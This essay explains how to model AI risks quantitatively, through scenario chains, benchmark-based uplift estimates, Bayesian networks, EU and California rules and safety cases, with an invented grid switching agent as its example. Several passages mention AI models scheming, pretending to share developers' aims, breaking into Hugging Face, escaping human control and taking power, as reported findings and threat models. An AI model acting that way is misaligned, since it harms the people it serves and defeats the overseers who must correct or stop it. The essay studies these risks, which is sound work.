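2. Break each scenario into factors. For cyberattacks, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
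3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different scores. The change from the baseline is the uplift.
6. Combine the estimates with a Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation.

The baseline, in step 3, comes mainly from past incident rates and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test this review, the team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and planted errors.

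In the control room, the baseline is people doing the switching themselves. If they made one wrong order a year, with no approval step and the same later barriers, the city would have 0.0006 blackouts a year. The agent's 0.0012 would then be double the baseline. If people made three wrong orders a year, the baseline would be 0.0018, and the agent would reduce the risk by a third.

For step 4, Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks because they are cheap to run on every new model. They also considered red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These methods give richer evidence, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one model that may soon be out of date. The team looked for benchmarks that models had not yet mastered, with fixed scoring and tasks that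 it could rank by difficulty.

Step 5 connects the scores to the scenario. The experts imagine a model for which a particular task is the hardest it can do reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate each factor for that model. With a benchmark for switching agents, the answers for the first factor might be:

| Hardest task the agent can do reliably | Wrong orders a year | City-wide blackouts a year |
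|---|---|---|
| Switch off one line as instructed | 12 | 0.0036 |
| Plan a full day's switching | 8 | 0.0024 |
| Notice that the schedule contradicts the measurements | 4 | 0.0012 |
| Make a new plan when a repair runs late | 1 | 0.0003 |

When a new agent comes out, the company runs the benchmark and uses the score to estimate the risk, without consulting the experts again. A more capable agent is safer in this example, but in the cyber scenarios greater capability usually helps the attacker.

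The mapping is the weakest part of the method because it depends on how well the benchmark matches the real task. An agent might notice a contradiction in a simple test but miss it among hundreds of readings. Murray and colleagues also use only one benchmark per factor, though a factor may depend on several abilities.

In step 6, each Monte Carlo draw takes all its values from one expert, so the simulation does not mix a pessimist's estimates with an optimist's into a combination that neither would accept. But the team assumes that some factors are independent when they probably are not. For example, more people would presumably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but the method does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success.

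### What the cyber study found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the six steps to nine scenarios. It compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The "current" level was the best performance on two cybersecurity benchmarks as of October 2025, which is now more than a year ago. The other was a hypothetical model that could do every task in both benchmarks.

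In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI raised the expected yearly damage above the baseline, and the hypothetical model raised it further. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from additional attackers, and in others it came mainly from attacks being more successful or more damaging.

The team calculated each factor's share of the increase in risk by comparing the logarithms of the factors' increases, which add up when the increases multiply. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and makes each one eight times as likely to succeed, so the risk becomes 16 times as large. Since 2 is 2¹, 8 is 2³ and 16 is 2⁴, the number of attacks accounts for a quarter of the increase and the success rate for three quarters.

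Most of these estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team had play five invented experts to cover all nine scenarios. Nine human cybersecurity experts worked on only one scenario, about ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate included a range and reasons, and there were two rounds.

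On the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts therefore expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. Their uncertainty also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody had seen such a system. The model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

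Current AI appeared to reduce the risk in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may be partly an effect of the method. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and this lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the control room, cutting the highest value for the limit check from 0.45 to 0.15 would reduce its mean from 0.15 to 0.1, so the estimated risk would fall by a third even though the check was no better.

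Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions. The main results are expected yearly damage, which multiplies likelihood by damage in the way Kaplan and Garrick distrust. The published ranges show uncertainty about that average but not how bad a single year could be. The methodology paper acknowledges that this approach probably underestimates total damage where a few extreme events cause most of it, and recommends modelling those events separately.

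### Broad bands

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that exact probabilities make sense for advanced AI, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates and can behave differently with each new version. They therefore ask assessors to choose a likelihood band that spans orders of magnitude and to record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice. The likelihood band and one of six severity levels together determine which of ten risk levels applies.

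According to Murray and colleagues, the assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if somebody misuses it. For the chatbot that could forge a water company's notice, the first probability is 1, because it can certainly write one. If the chance that somebody uses it to cause panic in a given year is 0.02, and the chance that people then come to harm is 0.1, the likelihood of harm that year is 0.002, or 1 in 500. This method is much quicker than estimating ten separate steps, but it does not show which step a safeguard should target.

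Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than exact figures do. A band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year would contain all three estimates for the control room (0.0012, 0.0032 and 0.0039), so assessors could agree on the band without settling how often the operator fails. But the control room would stay in the same band if the company repaired the shared measurements and cut the risk from 0.0032 to 0.0012. A much smaller improvement, from 0.0011 to 0.0009, would move it into a lower band.

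### Larger networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) centres its method on Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues use a network to calculate the result of one chain of events. Jackson and colleagues want networks that also include defences and wider conditions, and that can show how close a model is to a level of risk society should not accept.

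Their proposal includes a way to combine an expert's opinion with data. The analyst treats the opinion as the result of imaginary tests, with more tests for a more confident expert. Suppose an engineer thinks the limit check fails 10% of the time, and the analyst counts this opinion as 2 failures in 20 imaginary tests. If the company then runs 30 real tests and sees 6 failures, the combined total is 8 failures in 50, so the new estimate is 16%. The engineer's opinion matters less as real tests accumulate.

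A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), compares the two approaches and points out that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. For example, operators may relax as the agent becomes more reliable, which makes its remaining errors more dangerous and might lead the company to restrict it again. An analyst would need a more complicated kind of network to represent that cycle.

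Large networks also need many estimates. A node that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of their 8 combinations, and a node that depends on ten needs 1,024. Few experts could estimate so many probabilities sensibly, so small networks are more realistic for now.

Bands are enough for a first look at many different dangers. A chain with a range for each step is more useful to a company choosing between safeguards. A network is worth the extra work when several steps share a cause.

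### Are the figures falsely precise?

The figure of 0.0012 a year looks like a measurement, but all five figures behind it are guesses. Readers may remember the number and forget the guesses. Adding steps to the chain can make the result look more accurate while making it more sensitive to weak assumptions. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that participants doubted whether complex models were worth building with such poor data.

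One of those assumptions is that the factors are independent. Five factors form ten pairs that could be connected, and ten factors form 45. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat the factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. In the control room, overlooking a connection in one of the ten pairs made the estimate 2.7 times too low.

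One answer to the charge of false precision is that numbers reveal disagreements that words hide. Two engineers may both call the blackout risk "low" when one means once in 50 years and the other once in 5,000. If they put a number on each step in the chain, they may find that they disagree only about the operator, and a realistic drill could settle that.

Murray and colleagues also see an advantage in using figures because they can be shown to be wrong. If analysts predict that AI will increase damage tenfold and damage stays level, they have to review the model. A prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" fits almost any outcome.

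For rare events, this test needs many sites or a long wait. Over five years, 500 control rooms should have about 3 city-wide blackouts if the lower estimate is right and 8 if the higher one is. Eight or more would be strong evidence against the lower estimate, because if that estimate were right and the sites failed independently, the chance of seeing so many would be only about 1 in 80. But the company will probably have replaced the agent several times in those five years. It can test individual steps much sooner. If its figure of 0.1 for the limit check is right, about 20 of 200 deliberately wrong orders sent to the check in a simulator should get through. If 60 do, the company knows within a day that the figure is wrong.

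Kaplan and Garrick would say that analysts need not wait for better data before using probabilities because, in their view, probability is for handling a lack of data, while statistics is for handling data. Someone who gives a blackout a probability of 0.1 is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a winning ticket, blindfolded, from a basket of 1,000 tickets with 100 winners. This is a clear statement of belief even if nobody has ever seen the event. The belief may still be wrong, so the figure needs to come with a range and reasons.

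The objection is weaker against comparisons than against a single total. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which safeguard would help most. Suppose the grid company can halve either how often the line measurements are out of date or how often the protective equipment fails. In the network, either change cuts the blackout rate from 0.0032 to 0.0016, so the company should choose the cheaper one. That advice would be the same if the agent made 12 wrong orders a year instead of 4.

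## What do regulators ask for, and what do AI developers publish?

The grid company wrote its scenario to decide which safeguard to pay for, but the largest AI developers now also have a legal reason to write scenarios. The European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models, meaning risks that arise from the models' exceptional capabilities and could affect the whole EU market.

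Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can expect less paperwork than those that prove compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

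### What the Code requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. For each such risk, a developer has to:

1. Identify it (Measure 2.1). Four risks are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer also has to look for others.
2. Write scenarios (Measure 2.2). Their number and level of detail must be "appropriate".
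3. Model the risk (Measure 3.3). The developer must use methods that are at least state of the art, build on the scenarios, and take into account what it has learned from sources such as model tests and past incidents.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of harm (Measure 3.4).
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1). If it is not, the developer must reduce it before going ahead (Measure 4.2).
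6. Report the results and justify the decision to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules (Measures 7.2 and 7.3).

Because of the third step, a developer cannot meet the Code with test scores alone, but the Code does not prescribe a method. Its glossary defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", without specifying what the scenario should include. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, and Jackson and colleagues report that nobody agrees on what that is for AI risk modelling. An event tree, a Bayesian network or a careful narrative might all qualify. For the fourth step, a developer can give a single word such as "moderate".

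One argument for this freedom is that methods are still developing, as the drafters acknowledged, and a technique prescribed in 2025 might already be out of date. But the freedom also means the AI Office may receive reports it cannot easily compare.

The Code is much more exact about accidents that have already happened. After a serious incident, a developer has to send the AI Office a report whose contents closely match the five parts of a scenario:

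| Part of a scenario | What the incident report must include |
|---|---|
| Hazard and initiating event | The model, its harmful outputs, the inputs behind them and the start date |
| Preconditions | Other factors that contributed to those outputs |
| Intermediate events | The chain of events that led to the incident |
| Barriers | Any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around |
| Harm | The damage and who suffered it |

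A developer could use the same headings to describe a scenario for an accident that has not happened yet. The AI Office could then compare the scenario with later incidents, heading by heading.

### The four compulsory risks, checked against the five parts

The Code describes each compulsory risk in a few sentences. These are not meant to be complete scenarios, since writing those is the developer's job, but checking them against the five parts shows how much work remains:

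| | Weapons | Loss of control | Cyberattacks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | Implied: a model that makes weapons easier to build | Named: deception, self-replication and similar traits | Named: automated discovery of software flaws | Named: skill at persuasion and deception |
| **Preconditions** | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named: people do not notice the influence |
| **Intermediate events** | Named: the stages from design to use | Named, but only one: people can no longer direct or stop the model | Implied: a large-scale attack | Named: people's beliefs or behaviour change |
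| **Barriers** | Absent | Implied: the ability to shut the model down | Absent | Absent |
| **Harm** | Implied: victims of an attack or accident | Absent | Implied: damage to critical infrastructure | Named broadly: damage to democracy and rights |

None of the four includes an initiating event or the amount of harm that would follow. The description of loss of control ends at a barrier failure, when people can no longer shut the model down.

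An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of risk, including a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of the surroundings. An author can search this list for preconditions to put in the second row.

### What has applied since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

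Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some politicians want the Office to be more active. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

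The Code applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, and its drafters expected only 5 to 15 such companies, so the invented hospital and grid company would not have to write scenarios under it. Their systems might instead come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

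### California's law

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk" and to publish their risk assessments and protective measures. A risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

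The law therefore specifies how the final harm is measured and how large it must be, which the Code does not. It leaves the rest of the chain open, and Jackson and colleagues count it, along with the EU rules, among those that largely leave the method undefined. The size threshold also limits which harms a developer has to consider. The forty infections in the flooded town and the false clip that changed who became mayor would both fall far below it. A nine-hour blackout of 300,000 homes might qualify, depending on how many people relied on electrical medical equipment.

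### Why developers publish thresholds

A developer can follow the EU Code without publishing any scenarios. The developer sends the full report to the AI Office and has to publish a version only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The public version can be a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results.

Developers publish more about what their models can do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as examples. Each level describes capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. In a scenario, such a level would supply the hazard and some of the barriers. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research used a training technique to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. That result shows how well one barrier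 worked in testing. Whoever writes the scenario still has to add what the model had access to, what it did next and who was hurt.

Touzet and colleagues found that publicly available scenarios tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also criticized capability-based analyses for overlooking how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how harm occurs.

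These omissions can matter a lot. In a hypothetical comparison, model A is better at hacking than model B, but model A's developer gives access only to vetted security firms, while anyone can download model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a hacking test | 80% | 50% |
| Attackers who get access | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attacks by each attacker per year | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks that succeed only because of the model | 4% | 1% |
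| Extra successful attacks per year | 2 | 50 |

If the threshold is a score of 70%, only model A needs stronger safeguards, though model B leads to 25 times as many successful attacks. The score doesn't reflect who can use the model (a precondition), how many attackers there are, or how much harm they do. A model would get the same score whether it led to fifty attacks on online shops or fifty on hospitals.

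Thresholds still have practical advantages. Before release, a developer can measure a model's capabilities but can only guess at the number of attackers. Thresholds also help developers plan ahead, since under the Code they must state which safeguards each level would require and estimate when a model will reach the next level. Feakins and colleagues note that leading developers have accepted a duty not to advance capabilities without suitable risk management, and a threshold specifies when that duty requires them to act.

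Regulators also favour thresholds. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the Commission's research centre, recommend reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that reach a set level of capability or that companies will use in high-risk fields. The Code requires developers to define risk levels in terms of capabilities for the four compulsory risks. Adding estimates of risk is optional.

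Thresholds are therefore a sensible way to select models for closer examination, but they work poorly as a test of whether a model is safe enough, because model B would never be selected.

Older industries set requirements for safeguards in a different order. Engineers first assess the risk, then work out how dependable a safeguard has to be. Feakins and colleagues compare AI companies' levels with these requirements, which are called safety integrity levels. Suppose the grid company will accept a city-wide blackout no more than once in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 times a year. By its original estimate, 0.06 wrong orders a year reach the protective equipment. The equipment may therefore fail on at most 0.0005 / 0.06 = 0.8% of demands, or about once in 120. The company could not have worked out this limit by testing how capable the agent is. The equipment currently fails once in 50 demands, so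 the company needs better equipment or fewer wrong orders.

### Can a safety case replace the scenarios?

Some developers also plan to use safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use. For the control room, a safety case might make this claim and support it with three pieces of evidence:

- The agent will black out the city no more than once in 800 years.
  - In a simulator, the limit check rejected 90% of wrong orders.
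  - In drills, operators caught 70% of wrong orders.
  - According to maintenance records, the protective equipment works 98% of the time.

The evidence is genuine and the arithmetic is right. But someone who starts instead by asking how a wrong order could get past all three barriers has a reason to look for a shared cause, such as the measurements that the limit check and the operator both rely on. A careful reviewer of the safety case might also find the shared cause, but only by looking for ways the claim could be false.

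Touzet and colleagues make a similar objection. They argue that safety cases cannot replace either half of risk modelling, because safety cases are not meant to provide a comprehensive set of scenarios or to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, defend safety cases by criticizing how AI researchers use them. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries adopted it later. Engineers in those industries start the safety case during design and update it until they retire the system. The safety case rests on a risk assessment, which begins with identifying hazards. Feakins and colleagues argue that in much of the work on AI, researchers instead try to show that a finished model is safe because testers have found nothing wrong with it. They contrast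 this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because test flights did not crash.

Feakins and colleagues also respond to two criticisms from within the AI field. Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues object that a safety case lets a developer stop testing once it has one compelling argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads British military practice, in which evaluation continues until a system goes out of service. They concede that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

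To illustrate what they want, they sketch an argument that a frontier model will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. They do not test whether the argument would change a developer's decision.

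A safety case can deal thoroughly with two dangers and omit a third, and better arguments about the first two won't fix the omission. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which hazardous events a frontier developer should include, or who should decide. Somebody has to search for these events, as Touzet and colleagues recommend.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Touzet and colleagues object to using a safety case in place of scenarios, and Feakins and colleagues object to a safety case that isn't based on a proper risk assessment. The EU Code in effect requires both a justification of why the risks are acceptable and the results of the risk modelling. It also has developers state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the control room, one such condition would be that the measurements go out of date.

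The papers differ more sharply on how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators could set limits in advance and compare each developer's results with them. Feakins and colleagues point to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A fixed limit is easier to enforce, but a company that has met it has no reason to improve further. The British principle gives companies a reason to keep improving, though it relies on honest estimates of cost and benefit.

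### Who should write the scenarios, and who should check them?

The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop agreed that building a scenario takes people who know the field, such as hospital security, and people who understand how AI changes the work of attackers and defenders. Few individuals know both, so the choice of team matters.

Some participants wanted developers to write at least a first version, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend using their own information. This division makes sense because a developer knows its model best but also has the most to gain from a reassuring answer. Participants also thought that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Under the EU Code, developers select their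 own evaluators and explain the choice.

Participants wanted different audiences to have different levels of access to risk scenarios. The public might learn that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals would probably start with the booking system, while a trusted technical body would see each step and its probability. Some participants also wanted legal protection for anyone who discloses a scenario before a safeguard exists. Without it, a developer that reports a weakness could be sued for having known about it.

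Participants left several matters open:

- **Which institution should do the checking?** They considered insurers, product-testing laboratories and standards bodies as models, but found all of them imperfect.
- **Who should combine the results?** One possible model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent studies. But it works by consensus, which gives governments a chance to press for cautious conclusions, and AI developers would have similar motives.
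- **How often should scenarios change?** Participants did not agree on a frequency. Most thought that new evidence, such as a more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision, and that a fixed schedule was not enough.

Under the Code, a developer has to update its report when something important changes, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office needs enough skilled people to read these reports. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

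## What do such scenarios miss?

A reader at the AI Office can question every step in a developer's scenario but will find it much harder to notice a step the developer left out, because nothing on the page points to it.

### Missing branches

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they published in 1978, in which college students saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

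Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing failures into "all other problems". People moved only a small part of them:

| Group | Branches removed | Correct share for "other" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

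"Correct" here means consistent with the answers of similar people who saw the full tree. People attributed most of the failures from the removed branches to the branches they could still see. For example, the students in the first row attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

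Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures into "other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and cars are far more familiar than AI agents.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of causes they cannot see, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust the tree's author to have included everything important. The first was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and the second sometimes added to it. If so, warning reviewers that a scenario may be incomplete will not help much. Having them list the ways an accident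 could happen before they see the author's version would work better.

The layout of a tree also affects how important its branches seem. The original 1978 paper, *Fault Trees*, reports that people considered a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Splitting the operator's mistakes into four boxes while putting the limit check in one may therefore make readers worry too much about the operator.

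Slovic and colleagues also list what experts tend to overlook, including how parts of a system affect each other. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. The list also includes how people respond to safeguards. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly losses can rise. Someone writing a scenario for the grid company could make the same mistake by adding a limit check and assuming that operators will watch the screen as closely as before.

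### Planted errors in a cyberattack scenario

The reviewer in Murray and colleagues' test, who objected to all three planted figures, had an easier task than the mechanics. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company, and these were the false figures:

| Step | Original | Planted | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the company's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
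| Gain administrator access | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collect confidential files | 90% | 25% | Would not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

The team had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, which an ordinary reviewer would have no reason to suspect. The team also did not publish the reviewer's comments on the nine genuine figures. If the reviewer had objected to most of those too, catching the three false ones would be weak evidence that the reviewer could tell false figures from genuine ones.

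The test also involved only wrong numbers on steps the reviewer could see. It would be easy to match the car experiment by deleting three steps from a scenario and counting how many reviewers point out that they are missing. That result would be more informative, because reviewers can at least see a wrong number and disagree with it.

Language models could review many more scenarios than human experts can, but the published checks on them have a similar gap. Murray and colleagues found that their model's estimates moved in the right direction when they made the attacker more skilled or the defences stronger. When they based the estimates on two different benchmarks of similar skills, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. In every test the model received a chain that somebody else had written, so the tests did not measure whether it would notice a missing step. Murray and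 colleagues also note that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Why detail is persuasive

A flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America must be at least as likely as a California earthquake that causes such a flood, because every flood caused that way also counts as a flood in North America. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to each estimate the chance of one of these two events in the following year (*Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

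Professional forecasters made the same error. At a congress in Istanbul, 115 participants each estimated the chance of one of two scenarios for 1983. Those who read about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it 0.14% on average. Those who read about the same suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland gave the combination 0.47%, more than three times as much.

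Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A suspension of relations seems quite likely if the Soviet Union invades Poland, and this impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. In their experiments, adding a cause tended to raise estimates when the cause was plausible but did not come to mind immediately.

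A good risk scenario contains specific details that can make it seem more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely. In the invented election for mayor, the candidate's night in hospital makes the false clip more believable to voters, and it may also make the scenario more believable to the election office. Multiplying the estimates for the steps keeps this error out of the final figure, provided the estimates are sound. The error can still affect the choice of which scenarios to model, and it can still mislead a manager who remembers the story but forgets the number.

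People are less likely to rate a combination of events as more common than one of those events when they are asked for numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when students also had to say how many of the men were over 55. An election office could likewise ask, "Of 100 close elections, in how many would somebody post a false clip?" and "In how many of the 100 would somebody post one and change the result?"

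### When several teams assess the same risk

If the choice of steps depends on what comes to mind, different analysts should produce different assessments of the same site. Around 2000, a European research project called ASSURANCE asked seven teams to assess the risks of one ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen differed widely because the teams chose different methods, data and assumptions.

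Nobody could say which team was right, because serious ammonia leaks are rare. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which predictions could be checked. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. When the embankment failed, its height was outside all seven ranges. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128.

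A range of estimates from one team of analysts is likely to be too narrow, because it leaves out what another team would have done differently. An AI developer could find out how much this matters by giving two teams the same hazard and keeping them apart until both have finished. The teams should compare the steps in their scenarios before their numbers, because a step that appears in only one version may be one the other team forgot.

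### Can a long chain make a risk look too small?

Vivid detail makes people overestimate how likely a whole story is. Some critics of AI risk estimates worry about the opposite error, in which an author splits a claim into many steps, gives each a cautious probability and multiplies them to get a figure that is far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

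The best-known case is an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
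| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

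The estimated probability of such a chain can be too low because the author doesn't fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. The fifth premise should be judged in a world where AI systems have already done enormous damage and people's first attempts to prevent it have failed, even if the premise seems unlikely today. The estimate can also be too low because the author is reluctant to use high probabilities. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, the whole chain has a 60% chance, but an author who gives each step 80% will arrive at 11%.

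Third, the chain may count only one route to catastrophe. Chin notes that people who predict a sudden AI takeover don't usually explain how it would physically happen. They treat catastrophe as the default outcome once a superintelligent system exists, whatever the route. Somebody who accepts this view can infer little about the total probability from a low probability for one route.

Murray and colleagues' cyberattack models have a related gap. When a network model has several routes to the same result, analysts normally add a "leak" term for the chance that the result comes about by a route the model omits. The team set this term to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes give an attacker a 19% chance of success and unlisted routes give an independent 5% chance, the true chance is 1 − (0.81 × 0.95), or about 23%.

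However, splitting a claim into steps is a good defence against the error that Tversky and Kahneman found. Someone who judges a takeover as a single story may be responding to how coherent the story is. Separate steps also let critics say which premises they reject. If a critic raised Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises to 60%, 80% and 60%, the total would rise to about 14%, and the critic and Carlsmith could debate those three premises.

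The same method can also exaggerate a risk. In 2022 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could end in disaster in many ways and that many things have to go right to avoid it. If six things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all six do is only 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of disaster. An author can therefore get a low or a high figure for the same event, depending on whether they list many steps needed for disaster or many needed for safety.

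Writing both chains is a sensible check. If one gives a 5% chance of disaster and the other gives 74%, at least one contains a mistake, and the author should find it before publishing either figure. Estimating the overall chance before multiplying the steps can reveal the same kind of conflict.

### A category for everything else

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they were worried about the scenarios its analysts had not thought of, so careful work on the others could not satisfy them. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that no list of scenarios is complete, but denied that this was a reason not to build reactors, because an assessment of any alternative would be incomplete too.

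"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes adding one more line to the list, to cover every scenario that nobody has thought of. This line needs a probability like any other. Analysts always have some evidence for estimating it, because none of these scenarios has happened yet. If one had, they would have put it on the list.

Bayes' theorem turns this evidence into an estimate. If surprises happen at an average rate of φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). For a rate of 3/T, this is e⁻³, or about 5%. An analyst who starts with no strong opinion about the rate and then sees no surprises in T years can therefore be about 95% sure that it is below 3/T. For control rooms that use the AI switching agent, this gives:

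| Experience without a surprise | Site-years | Surprises per site are probably below |
|---|---|---|
| One control room for a year | 1 | 3 a year |
| 500 control rooms for six months | 250 | 0.012 a year (once in 83 years) |
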